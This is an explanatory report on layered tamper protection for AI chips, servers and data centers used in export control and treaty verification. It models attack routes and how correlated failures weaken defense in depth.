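# Layered tamper protection for AI chips, servers and data centers

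## What tamper protection does at the chip, the server and the facility

Tamper protection consists of physical measures that make it hard to alter hardware, or read secrets out of it, without anyone noticing. Makers of payment terminals and cryptographic coprocessors have used it for decades. More recently, researchers have proposed it for AI accelerators, specialized chips such as Nvidia's H100 and B200 that train and run large AI models. An accelerator sits in a package, which is mounted on a circuit board inside a server. The server sits in a rack in a data center. Designers can put a protected boundary around any of these, and can nest one boundary inside another.

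Most proposals for tamper protection on AI accelerators treat the operator, the party that holds and runs the hardware, as the possible attacker. The protection has to convince a verifier, often in another country, that nobody has interfered with the chips. Most other hardware security protects the operator, such as a company that keeps a valuable model on its servers, from thieves, spies and the occasional disloyal employee, so the operator wants it to work.

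Export control is one reason to protect a chip from its own operator. A government may let accelerators leave the country on condition that they don't reach certain users. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats this as an especially promising near-term use and describes an operating license that the chip must renew periodically to keep working. A buyer who has broken the export conditions then has a motive to disable the license check. The same problem arises under a treaty in which states promise to limit their training runs but don't trust each other to comply. It also arises under domestic rules. The EU AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators have only the developers' own figures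 to rely on.

An operator has advantages over a burglar because it keeps the hardware for years, employs the technicians, and has legitimate reasons to open a server, but it may have to tamper with many more devices. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that someone stealing data might need to compromise only one device, while someone escaping a licensing rule might have to modify thousands or millions. A protection that fails on one device in a thousand could therefore be adequate for a treaty but disastrous for a company guarding its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model).

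The security features on today's chips were mostly designed for the older problem of protecting the user. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a major aim of chip security has been to protect the user's privacy, which is little help when the user is the attacker. According to CNAS, commercial versions do not typically aim to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. The H100 has a secure startup process and signed firmware, but Ansari cites a RAND finding that its designers had shared cloud servers in mind and that these features leave the chip's operation open to physical attack.

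### What a boundary can do

A tamper boundary is the physical surface inside which hardware is meant to be safe from interference that goes undetected or triggers no response. A layer is one such boundary with its own sensors, keys and checks. Four different things can happen at a boundary, and calling them all "tamper-proof" causes much of the confusion in this field.

Tamper resistance makes interference slow, difficult or expensive. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could set components in a material that is difficult to work with, which would make it costly to modify devices on an industrial scale. Tamper resistance stops only attackers who lack the resources to get through it.

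Tamper evidence means that tampering leaves marks a later inspection can find. One example is a seal across the lid of a server, like those nuclear inspectors have long used. Breaking the seal triggers no response, so the protection depends on the verifier being able to inspect the server afterwards and on the marks being hard to repair. Petrie and Aarne mention that some Cold War seals apparently turned out to be beatable.

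Tamper detection senses interference as it happens. For example, a fine conductor can run back and forth through the wall of an enclosure while a circuit measures its resistance. A cut or drill hole changes the resistance. Tamper response is the automatic reaction to detected interference. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a response that wipes the secret keys and can also blow many microscopic fuses on the accelerator, permanently disabling the chip.

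Which of these a scheme needs depends on whether the attacker is willing to be discovered. Evidence may be enough against a covert attacker, who gains only if the tampering stays undiscovered. Only resistance or a disabling response helps against an overt attacker, who accepts discovery.

The verifier usually cannot see the chips, so it relies on attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. The device signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature remotely. The check proves only that the holder of the private key signed the statement. An operator who copies the key out of one accelerator can sign any statement on any computer, and it will pass the check.

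The attestation depends on a root of trust, the component whose key and code every later security check relies on. When a chip starts, the root of trust verifies the first piece of firmware before letting it run. That firmware then verifies the next piece, and so on, so an error in the root of trust undermines every later check. Much of what a tamper boundary has to protect is this small component, along with any meters whose readings go into the attestation.

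A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that derives a secret from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. An enclosure PUF uses differences in the enclosure itself, such as the electrical properties of a mesh inside its wall. The device measures the mesh, computes its key from the measurements and keeps no permanent copy. Damage to the wall corrupts the measurements, so the device can no longer compute the key. Petrie and Aarne consider it an advantage that this needs no battery, since the secret lies in the material. But deriving the key might take seconds, which is too slow for some attacks, and losing the key stops further use of the accelerator only if the key unlocks something the accelerator needs to run.

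### The chip package

Petrie and Aarne write that a tamper-protection boundary could enclose a single chip, a single accelerator board, several accelerators in a server tray, many in a rack, or something larger, up to a whole data center. The smallest boundary encloses the chip and whatever shares its package, which on current accelerators includes stacks of fast memory. Any data that leaves the package, such as traffic to other accelerators, needs encryption because it passes through areas the operator controls.

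To alter logic on the chip, an attacker would probably need something like a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and add material at the scale of the chip's wiring. Semiconductor firms use these machines to find faults in their own products, so the machines will remain available, and O'Gara and colleagues report that they are getting cheaper. An attacker can also obtain some secrets without opening the package, because they leak through the chip's power consumption. According to Ansari, commercially available equipment can make the necessary measurements.

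Heat is the main constraint on enclosing an AI chip. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, all of which must pass from the face of the chip into a cooling plate. A protective layer between the two must be very thin and conduct heat very well, which rules out most of the features that make an enclosure strong. Most experience with tamper protection comes from smart cards and other low-power devices, where heat is rarely a problem.

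Repair is comparatively easy because data center technicians replace broken chips instead of fixing them, so the boundary around each chip can stay closed for its whole life. A breach also exposes only one accelerator, unless the attacker obtains a secret that works elsewhere.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through the accelerator instead of putting a protective barrier around it. Each block must approve the chip's operation, so an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Ansari puts each block at about 40,000 transistors. At that size, 10,000 blocks would use half a percent of the H100's 80 billion transistors. He doubts that such small blocks have room for the usual countermeasures against power measurement and induced faults, and he notes that they are exposed across the chip, with no single boundary around them.

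Any form of chip-level protection is also slow to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in protection would replace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work.

### The server and the rack

At the server level, the boundary is an enclosure around a tray or a whole rack. Nvidia's NVL72, for example, is a rack with 72 accelerators in trays of four, and each tray also holds ordinary processors and network cards. A boundary around the tray encloses the boards, the memory and the wiring between the four chips, which a boundary around the chip package does not cover. A boundary around the rack also encloses the switches that link all 72 accelerators.

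An attacker can open a metal enclosure with workshop tools, so any protection depends on the sensors in its walls and the response they trigger. Designers have far more room for both in an enclosure than on a chip package. Ansari sees this as the attraction of enclosures, since the whole defensive budget can go into one hardened perimeter. The drawback is that a flaw in that perimeter gives an attacker access to everything inside.

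An air-cooled server needs openings for airflow, but these may also admit a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path inside, and using radio signals to sense whether anyone has disturbed the foam. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the wall behind a similar barrier, or the liquid inside could run in a closed loop and transfer its heat at the wall. These are preliminary ideas, and O'Gara and colleagues say that existing protections still need extensive testing with high-performance AI chips.

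Repairs are a problem for large enclosures. Never reopening the enclosure would be best for security, but the more accelerators it holds, the sooner one of them fails. One option is to install spares and keep the enclosure running with a few dead chips. That works better in the NVL72, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in Google's grid-like TPU clusters, where a single dead chip disrupts the routing of traffic around it.

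### The building

The protected boundary can be the data center itself, which encloses the accelerators, network, storage and staff. Cooling hardly constrains this design, because air and water can move freely indoors and only the building's own cooling plant has to cross the walls. It is also the quickest option to set up, because larger enclosures need less tailoring to a particular accelerator.

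Fences, guards and badge readers give a facility serious protection against thieves, but most of these measures don't stop the operator, who employs the guards and the people who issue badges and can get in without any tools. A verifier can therefore rely only on what it can check for itself. Petrie and Aarne propose seals and round-the-clock cameras, modeled on nuclear monitoring. As they note, data centers typically have the cameras already, but a verifier would need some assurance that the footage is genuine and that nobody has turned the cameras away from the equipment.

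People and parts also have to cross this boundary every day. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, and the run stopped 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware faults caused 78 percent of the unexpected stops, so there were at most 363 unexpected hardware stops, or up to about 0.15 per accelerator per year. The table applies that rate to enclosures of different sizes and lists how many enclosures an operator would have to open to reach all 16,000 accelerators.

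| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Breaches needed to reach 16,000 | Hardware stops inside it per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package | 1 | 16,000 | 0.15 |
| NVL72 tray | 4 | 4,000 | 0.6 |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | 223 | 11 |
| Data center | 16,000 | 1 | about 2,450 |

The last column is rough because a restart cures some faults, others lie in network equipment outside the tray, and newer accelerators may fail more or less often than the H100. Still, every size involves a trade-off between the two columns. A package can stay shut for its working life, but the designer has to solve the heat problem, while a sealed rack would have a fault about once a month.

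An attacker's total cost depends on how many enclosures they must breach. Suppose it costs F to work out a method and c to apply it to each enclosure. Reaching N accelerators in enclosures of n each then costs about F + c × N/n. If c is $20,000 for every size of enclosure (an invented figure), reaching 16,000 accelerators costs $320 million package by package, $80 million tray by tray and about $4.5 million rack by rack, on top of F. A thief who wants one copy of the model weights pays only F + c, whatever the enclosure's size.

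Nobody outside government seems to have a good figure for c. Ansari thinks editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible, even for a state. Petrie and Aarne are more cautious. They expect that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate.

### What the existing standard covers

The closest thing to an official measure of tamper protection is FIPS 140-3, a United States standard for cryptographic modules, the devices that store keys and encrypt data with them. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019) describes four increasing levels of security, including physical requirements, for modules that federal agencies use.

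- Level 1 asks for production-grade components and little else.
- Level 2 adds tamper evidence and, in the summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019), an opaque covering or enclosure.
- Level 3 requires a strong enclosure that detects tampering at its removable covers and doors and responds by immediately erasing unprotected keys.
- Level 4 extends detection and response to the entire enclosure. The module must also withstand deliberately induced faults and stay secure outside its normal operating range, for example of temperature or voltage.

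These details of the upper levels come from AMD's *Physical Security* (2024), a primer on the standard. The primer lists three kinds of module: a single chip, several chips built into a larger product, and several chips in their own enclosure. The standard does not cover a facility layer, because none of these modules is a building.

Few products reach Level 4, the top level. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers did break an older IBM coprocessor. The makers publish little about how the protections work, so outsiders have no good way to judge them.

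A Level 4 certificate also doesn't guarantee protection against state attackers. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, call FIPS 140-3 a foundation but say that its designers did not have nation-state attackers explicitly in scope. They want a new specification for a sealed module that would protect model weights from theft, with stronger defenses against physical, electromagnetic and power-analysis attacks. Under a treaty, the attacker might be a state that also owns the building, which would make the hardware even harder to protect.

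O'Gara and colleagues recommend layering because no single boundary is certain to hold, and Petrie and Aarne think that a larger enclosure around a protected chip could make it harder to bring tools up to the chip. But a state with a laboratory that can edit silicon will take the server tray there rather than work in the data center, and opening the tray's lid may then take ten minutes. If opening the lid erases a key that the tray's four chips need, the chips will not run, however good the laboratory's equipment is. Whether a second or third boundary stops an attacker who can defeat the first therefore depends on more than the number of boundaries.

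## Which attacks have to cross every layer

An assessment of a layered scheme should start with a written claim about what the layers must achieve together. Suppose a treaty covers a data hall with 1,000 servers of four accelerators each. The parties agree that the operator must not be able to alter more than 1 percent of the accelerators (40, or ten whole servers) without the verifier learning of it within 30 days. The assessor then names the attacker, lists the routes that attacker could take to make the claim false, and marks the layers each route crosses.

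As worded, the claim still holds if the operator alters the entire hall and the verifier finds out on day 30, after up to 120,000 accelerator-days of unrestricted use. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s over 56 days, according to Petrie and Aarne, which is about 115,000 accelerator-days. The 40 accelerators that the claim tolerates indefinitely would need almost eight years to do the same work. If the treaty is about training large models, negotiators should therefore shorten the 30 days before they argue over the 1 percent. Even 1 percent is far too high if the aim is to keep model weights secret.

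The word "altered" in the claim does not cover an accelerator that the operator leaves intact and uses for forbidden work, and it may not cover a missing one. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company facing random inspections would tamper with only a few devices, which it could plausibly report as lost. The claim should therefore count every missing accelerator as altered. It should also include a probability, since no tamper protection is certain to work.

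### Covert and overt attackers

Cryptographers have a precise way to state that probability. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell studied computations in which parties who distrust each other work out a joint result from private inputs. Earlier work mostly assumed that a dishonest party would either follow the rules while trying to learn more than it should, or do anything at all. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, who will break the rules but does not want to be caught. They thought this described many companies, politicians and diplomats.

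Their definition requires the protocol to detect any cheating attempt with a probability of at least ε, called the deterrence factor. In their basic construction, one party sends two scrambled copies of a computation and the other opens one at random to check it. A sender who falsifies one copy has a 50 percent chance of being caught, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10.

ε is the probability of detection given that a party cheats. A party that cheats in one run out of 100 can't be caught in more than 1 percent of all runs, however good the protocol is. For the hall, the verifier should likewise ask how likely detection is if the operator alters the accelerators. Aumann and Lindell also require the protocol itself to detect cheating and never to accuse an honest party. They rejected a looser definition that required cheating only to leave a statistical trace that someone could find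 in principle. By the same standard, a broken seal that no inspector checks does not increase ε.

The detection probability ε needed to deter an operator depends on what it would gain and lose by cheating. Suppose the operator gains G by altering the accelerators, whether or not it is detected, and loses L if it is detected. It then comes out ahead on average if G is greater than ε × L. If L is five times G, any detection probability above 20 percent should deter a calculating operator. If L is smaller than G, even certain detection won't deter the operator, which makes it an overt attacker.

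A state can be a covert adversary for years and then become an overt one. Petrie and Aarne treat a state under treaty verification as covert, because verification has no purpose once a state openly refuses to comply. For hardware meant to enforce a treaty in the future, they allow for both secret cheating and an open break. CNAS adds a third context, minimally adversarial, and says the defenses on-chip mechanisms need depend on which of the three applies.

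Against a covert attacker, anything that reliably alerts the verifier to tampering raises ε. Seals and cameras do this, as does an enclosure PUF, because the verifier stops receiving valid signatures once the enclosure wall is damaged. Against an overt attacker, who is willing to be detected, these measures only confirm the attack, so the verifier needs tamper resistance or a response that disables the accelerators before the attacker can remove the controls.

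Ansari recommends tamper-evident assurance modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating but cannot switch off a reactor. That standard suits a state that wants to stay in a treaty but does little to stop one that has decided to leave.

The hall therefore needs two claims:

- **Secret alteration:** if the operator alters or removes more than 40 accelerators, the verifier learns of it within 30 days with a probability of at least 90 percent.
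- **Open seizure:** a year after the operator expels the verifier, no more than 5 percent of the accelerators run without the verifier's consent.

The percentages are only examples. A layer can do a lot for one of these claims and nothing for the other.

### Six routes through one hall

Suppose each accelerator package in the hall has a protective barrier, each server sits in an enclosure that erases a key when someone opens it, and the verifier has seals and cameras in the building. The operator is a covert attacker. The table marks the layers that each attack route crosses.

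| Route | Package | Server | Facility | Accelerators affected each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an installed server | Only if the target is on the chip | Yes | No, staff are already inside | Up to 4 |
| Removing a server to a laboratory | Only if the target is on the chip | Yes | Yes, on the way out | Up to 4 |
| Altering hardware before installation | Only if already sealed | Only if already sealed | No, it arrives as a normal delivery | Up to a whole production run |
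| Swapping parts during repair | No, the whole package is replaced | Yes, with permission | Yes, with permission | Usually 1 to 4 |
| Misusing unaltered chips | No | No | No | Up to 4,000 |
| Presenting false attestations from elsewhere | No | No | No | Depends on the stolen keys |

Taking the hardware to a laboratory is the only attack that can cross all three layers without permission, and then only if the attacker needs something on the chip itself. Defense in depth requires that the attacker's route cross each layer. Although the package is inside the server and the server is inside the hall, an attacker has to cross a layer only if they start outside it, their target is inside it, and it is already closed. The operator's technicians start inside the hall, so they don't have to break into it. An attack on the wiring between a server's four chips doesn't have to open their packages, because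 the wiring lies outside them. A part altered at the factory doesn't have to get past the server's lid, because it was inside before the lid was closed.

Even when an attacker takes a server to a laboratory, the layers do different jobs. The cameras can show that the server left, but not what happens to it afterwards, and its departure may not look suspicious if operators routinely send servers away for repair. The enclosure reacts when someone opens it, and after that only the package protects the chip.

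Tamper protection mostly can't prevent the misuse of unaltered chips. For example, training the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10^23 operations. Ansari cites a RAND analysis showing that a developer could in theory have hidden that run by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each, without opening a server. The physical layers can protect the meters that count the operations, but the verifier still has to recognize that the jobs belong together. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centers, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their workloads.

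An attacker needs signing keys to produce false attestations, and those keys could come from accelerators that were never in the hall. The verifier can time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a prompt reply must come from nearby. But this only locates the computer that holds the key, which might be in the next building.

A full assessment would need more rows. Petrie and Aarne mention, for instance, that an operator could secretly connect clusters it has declared to be separate. The extra link would run between servers, so the package and server layers would not detect it, and the building's cameras or an inspector would have to. They also list firmware flaws, which an attacker can exploit without crossing any physical boundary.

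The claim about secret alteration fails if even one route gives the operator an affordable way to alter more than 40 accelerators unnoticed. A better sensor in the server wall makes it harder to open a server in the hall or in a laboratory, but it doesn't protect against parts altered at the factory. An operator will take the easiest route available, so improvements should start with the routes that cross the fewest layers.

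### Who controls the building

The facility layer works differently when the operator is the defender. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) draft requirements for protecting model weights from the world's most capable states. They assume an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Systems with access to the weights must be kept in a Red Zone, a hardened area with continuous walls, floor and ceiling. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors. Two employees with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. Shielded racks block radio emissions, and the accelerators have their own tamper protection.

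An outside attacker trying to open one of these accelerators must get past each of these layers in turn. The draft calls for further layers around the Red Zone, such as fences and controlled areas, to make guards more likely to detect an intruder early. Nested boundaries provide defense in depth here, except against insiders and suppliers, for whom the draft has separate rules.

Most of these measures would be worthless to a foreign verifier, because the people who carry them out work for the operator. The draft even lets the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredit the facility. That is reasonable for a company guarding its own property, but under a treaty the party that might cheat would be accrediting its own facility.

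The two aims can also conflict. The SL5 draft cuts the protected network off from all external networks, but a verifier abroad who relies on live attestation needs signed messages to leave the building. The parties would have to agree on a narrow outgoing channel that can't also carry the weights.

Guards and cameras protect against tampering by the operator only if the verifier controls the evidence they produce. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining attestation from the computers, tamper-evident cameras that third parties can access, and verifiable access controls. Aarne says much of the technology exists in separate pieces, but making it work across a whole data center needs more research and precise standards.

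In the hall, the verifier controls the evidence only if it approves where each camera points, each camera signs its footage with a key the operator doesn't have, and any unexplained gap in the footage counts as an alarm. Door records need the same protection. If the operator can edit the footage or explain away every gap, the assessor should enter "No" in the facility column, even for the trip to the laboratory.

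Even a facility layer that the verifier controls can only detect tampering. An operator acting openly can cover the cameras and send the inspectors home, and the verifier's guards could not hold the building against the host state. The facility layer therefore supports the claim about secret alteration, but in an open seizure it provides little more than a warning.

Many halls would face both kinds of attacker, since the operator's weights need protection from foreign spies while a treaty verifier watches the operator. The assessor should then fill in the table once for each attacker, counting the fence and the guards against the spies but not against the operator.

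### Hardware altered before it arrives

The layers close from the inside out. A factory seals the package, an assembler closes the server, and the building's protection begins when the server is delivered. Anyone who alters the hardware before a layer closes never has to cross it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install backdoors that "bypass all other security mechanisms." Such a chip would arrive behind intact seals and could send valid attestations, because its key is genuine.

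An attacker can also divert hardware instead of altering it. Petrie and Aarne consider designs in which a separate "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator. If a factory adds this processor late, someone could divert accelerators before it is added, and they would have no protection and never appear in the hall's count. Building the guarantee processor into the main chip makes diversion harder, because the factory prints both from the same mask. But chip changes take the longest to arrive, so the schemes that can be deployed soonest are also the most exposed to diversion.

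A treaty makes the problem harder because the states being verified may help design the protection. A state could steer the enclosure's design toward a weakness that only it knows how to exploit. Petrie and Aarne think it may be very difficult to rule this out with confidence.

The available checks catch some of these attacks. A registry that tracks each accelerator from factory to destruction could reveal that some are missing, and Ansari considers one feasible in the near term. The SL5 draft asks organizations to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, such as by confirming that they reject unsigned firmware. A dormant backdoor could pass that test. The draft also calls for X-ray and material analysis of critical parts, but researchers have demonstrated chip alterations that leave the layout unchanged and would probably be undetectable even with an electron microscope.

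*ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, a post by the blockchain research organization Flashbots, distinguishes protecting a finished chip from protecting it against the people who make and handle it. Flashbots considers supply-chain protection less explored for its purposes and says it needs more fundamental research, but thinks a verifiable supply chain is within reach.

### Whether attacks on single chips scale

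Ansari doubts that even a state could afford to tamper with thousands of chips one by one. He argues that supply-chain compromise is the more serious threat, because a backdoor inserted at the factory ends up in every chip in a production run. If he is right, designers could spend less on the chip package and more on checking factories.

Whether an attack has to cross every layer depends on how many accelerators the attacker needs. Petrie and Aarne write that scaling a hardware attack depends on its success rate, the available equipment, and the time and cost of each modification. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a state has ten suitable machines, runs each for 20 hours a day, needs ten hours per accelerator and ruins one accelerator in five. It attempts 20 accelerators a day and succeeds with 16.

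| Goal | Time with ten machines |
|---|---|
| Alter 41 accelerators, just over the hall's limit | Under 3 days |
| Work through all 4,000 in the hall | 200 days |
| Work through a national fleet of 1 million | 137 years |

On these figures, Ansari is right about the national fleet but not about the hall. The other layers could help against a covert operator, who would also have to explain about ten ruined accelerators and the absence of the servers while the laboratory worked on them. A state acting openly would not have to explain either, and it could buy more machines. With a thousand machines, it would get through the million accelerators in 500 days. Petrie and Aarne expect that a state openly breaking a treaty could assign thousands of technical experts to the problem and set up a systematic process for disabling the controls.

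The chip's design also changes these figures. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* warns that a sophisticated physical attack could target single points of failure in firmware-based controls, so it proposes spreading the check over thousands of blocks. If that raised the work from ten hours per accelerator to 100, altering 41 accelerators would take 26 days. If the weak point is on the circuit board, the attacker doesn't need to edit silicon, and Ansari's argument about the cost of editing it no longer applies.

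Some attacks on a single chip yield a result that works on all the others, which is known as a class break. One scheme that Petrie and Aarne discuss encrypts the firmware with a key from the enclosure, so that an accelerator becomes useless after tampering. But a sophisticated attacker would need only one usable copy of the firmware to unlock every device, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Similarly, a laboratory that takes one chip apart may find a flaw in its logic that software can exploit across the whole fleet, without repeating the expensive physical work.

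Supply-chain compromise scales as Ansari describes, but only for an attacker who can get into the supply chain. He notes that TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominate advanced chip manufacturing. A state that hosts one of their factories, or helps design the chip, is much better placed to carry out such an attack than one that buys finished servers from a rival.

A factory backdoor is also easier to find by sampling. If all 4,000 accelerators carry it, any one the verifier picks for destructive examination will contain the evidence. If a laboratory has altered only 41 of them, a randomly chosen accelerator has about a 1 percent chance of being an altered one. If the examination can't recognize the backdoor, however, a larger sample doesn't help.

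## How much protection several layers add when their failures are linked

Taking a server to a laboratory is the only route in the hall that can cross the building, the enclosure and the package. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these three layers has a 10 percent chance of failing. A layer fails against a covert attacker if it lets the attack through without alerting the verifier. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three layers fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. A fourth independent layer of the same quality would make it one in ten thousand.

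This product rule is the usual argument for nesting layers. It requires the layers to be statistically independent, so learning that one has failed must not change the odds that the others have. Two enclosures with the same sensor or supplier rarely meet that condition. The product is also so small that even a weak correlation between the layers' failures can add more risk than the product itself.

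### A cause that defeats every layer

A common-cause failure is a single event, flaw or capability that defeats several layers at once. The simplest way to allow for it is to give it a probability of its own, q_cc. If q1, q2 and q3 are the layers' chances of failing when the common cause is absent, the chance that all three fail is

P = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q1 × q2 × q3

If the common cause occurs, all the layers fail; otherwise, each has to fail separately. With an invented q_cc of 0.01 and the same 10 percent chance of failure for each layer, P is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011. That is about eleven times the 0.001 given by the product rule, and the common cause accounts for 91 percent of it. Adding layers vulnerable to the same cause cannot bring P below 0.01, so a designer has to weigh adding another layer against removing the cause.

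Testing each layer separately is unlikely to reveal a common cause of failure. A common cause that defeats every layer 1 percent of the time raises each layer's failure rate from 10 percent to only 10.9 percent, and a laboratory would need about 4,000 trials to tell the two rates apart with reasonable confidence. An assessor therefore has to look for common causes in the design.

Engineers have missed shared causes of failure before. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) cites the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary systems because the two were too similar. The value of q_cc also has to cover events that nobody has thought of or taken seriously. In 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released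 several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. According to *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), the flow was well above the worst case that an earlier risk analysis had considered credible. Any estimate of q_cc for a new enclosure will rest mostly on judgment.

### A penalty for each added layer

Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, a short mathematical paper on computer security from the RAND Corporation, handles the link differently. He starts with n layers that each fail with probability p, and multiplies by a dependence factor f for every layer after the first:

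P = f^(n−1) × p^n

If f is 1, the layers are independent. If f is 3.3, an attacker who has beaten the first layer has a 33 percent chance, instead of 10 percent, of beating each later one, and the chance of beating all three is again about 0.011. Since f × p is a probability, f can't exceed 1/p, which is 10 here.

The two formulas agree for three layers but not for four. Under Lohn's formula, a fourth layer reduces P to 0.0036, about a third of its former value. Under the common-cause formula, it reduces P only to 0.0101. Lohn's formula suits layers where defeating one helps the attacker somewhat with the next. If a single flaw or stolen secret defeats every layer, his formula greatly overstates the protection that the fourth layer adds.

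Lohn also finds that dependence harms a scheme with many weak layers more than one with a few strong layers. He assumes that a layer's price rises steeply as its failure rate approaches the lowest achievable rate. If the best possible layer fails 1 percent of the time, three layers that each fail 10 percent of the time cost 33 units on his price curve, while seven that each fail 37 percent of the time cost 19. Both schemes fail 0.1 percent of the time if their layers are independent. With an f of 2, the three strong layers fail together 0.4 percent of the time and the seven weak ones 6.4 percent.

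### Attackers of different skill

Layers' failures can be linked even if the layers share no part, supplier or key, because the same attacker faces all of them. A team that can defeat a sensor mesh in an enclosure probably has good engineers, good instruments and plenty of time, which also help it attack the chip package.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80 percent of attackers are ordinary and defeat each layer with probability 0.01. The other 20 percent are skilled and defeat each layer with probability 0.46. Within each group, the layers fail independently.

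| Attackers | Share | Any one layer fails | All three layers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Skilled | 20% | 0.46 | 0.0973 |
| All | 100% | 0.10 | 0.0195 |

Each layer still fails 10 percent of the time on average, but all three fail together 1.95 percent of the time, more than 19 times as often as the product rule predicts. Skilled attackers account for almost all of these joint failures. Reducing the joint failure rate to one in a thousand would take seven layers instead of three.

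A treaty verifier usually faces one operator rather than a population of attackers. The 80 and 20 percent then express the verifier's uncertainty about how capable that operator is, and the verifier would have reason to revise them if one layer were breached. A verifier already sure that it faces a skilled state should use the middle row, where the layers fail together almost one time in ten.

Test results can also mislead when attackers vary in skill. If an enclosure's testers are no better than the ordinary attackers, they will report that each layer fails 1 percent of the time. Applying the product rule to that result gives a failure rate of one in a million attempts for the whole scheme, when the true rate is about one in 51.

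### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known evidence that separately built systems fail together comes from software. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on the same inputs, and the system takes the majority answer. Advocates expected this to make software much more reliable because they assumed the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

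Researchers had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the acceptance test would not filter the same faults out of all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million test cases.

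Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, we would expect about 126 such tests. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, where we would expect fewer than one.

In the published counts, a program picked at random failed on about 702 of the million tests, and both programs in a random pair failed on the same test about 13 times. Adding a second program therefore reduced failures by a factor of 54, compared with about 1,900 if the programs had failed independently. This fits the pattern Bloomfield and colleagues describe, in which a diverse second system typically reduces the probability of failure by one or two orders of magnitude. They add that experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others have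 repeatedly found correlated failures.

The shared mistakes were often subtle. The program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. The researchers did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so the students could not have picked them up from a classmate or a local course. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

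Enclosure designers at two companies that never speak to each other may also struggle with the same parts of a design, such as the point where a coolant pipe passes through the wall. They may have learned from the same textbooks and be working to the same standard. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) lists shared training and reference material among the reasons programmers misread a specification in the same way.

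The experiment shows that keeping designers apart is not enough to make their designs fail independently, and this lesson applies to tamper protection. The experiment's numbers don't apply, because the programs were short (at most about 1,000 lines), most of the students had little professional experience, and nobody was trying to make the programs fail.

### Choosing layers with different weaknesses

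*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* explains the theory behind this result. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so when one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, and the next program is more likely to fail on it too. The more the difficulty varies between inputs, the more strongly the failures are linked. The calculation for ordinary and skilled attackers has the same form, with attackers in place of inputs.

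That theory assumes that every team develops its program in the same general way. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended it to teams that use different methods, so that an input that is hard for one program may be easy for another. They showed that this makes joint failure less likely. In theory, joint failure can even be less likely than if the programs failed independently.

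Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied these ideas to deliberate attacks. For two defenses, A and B, facing an attack drawn at random from all those that might occur, they write

P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

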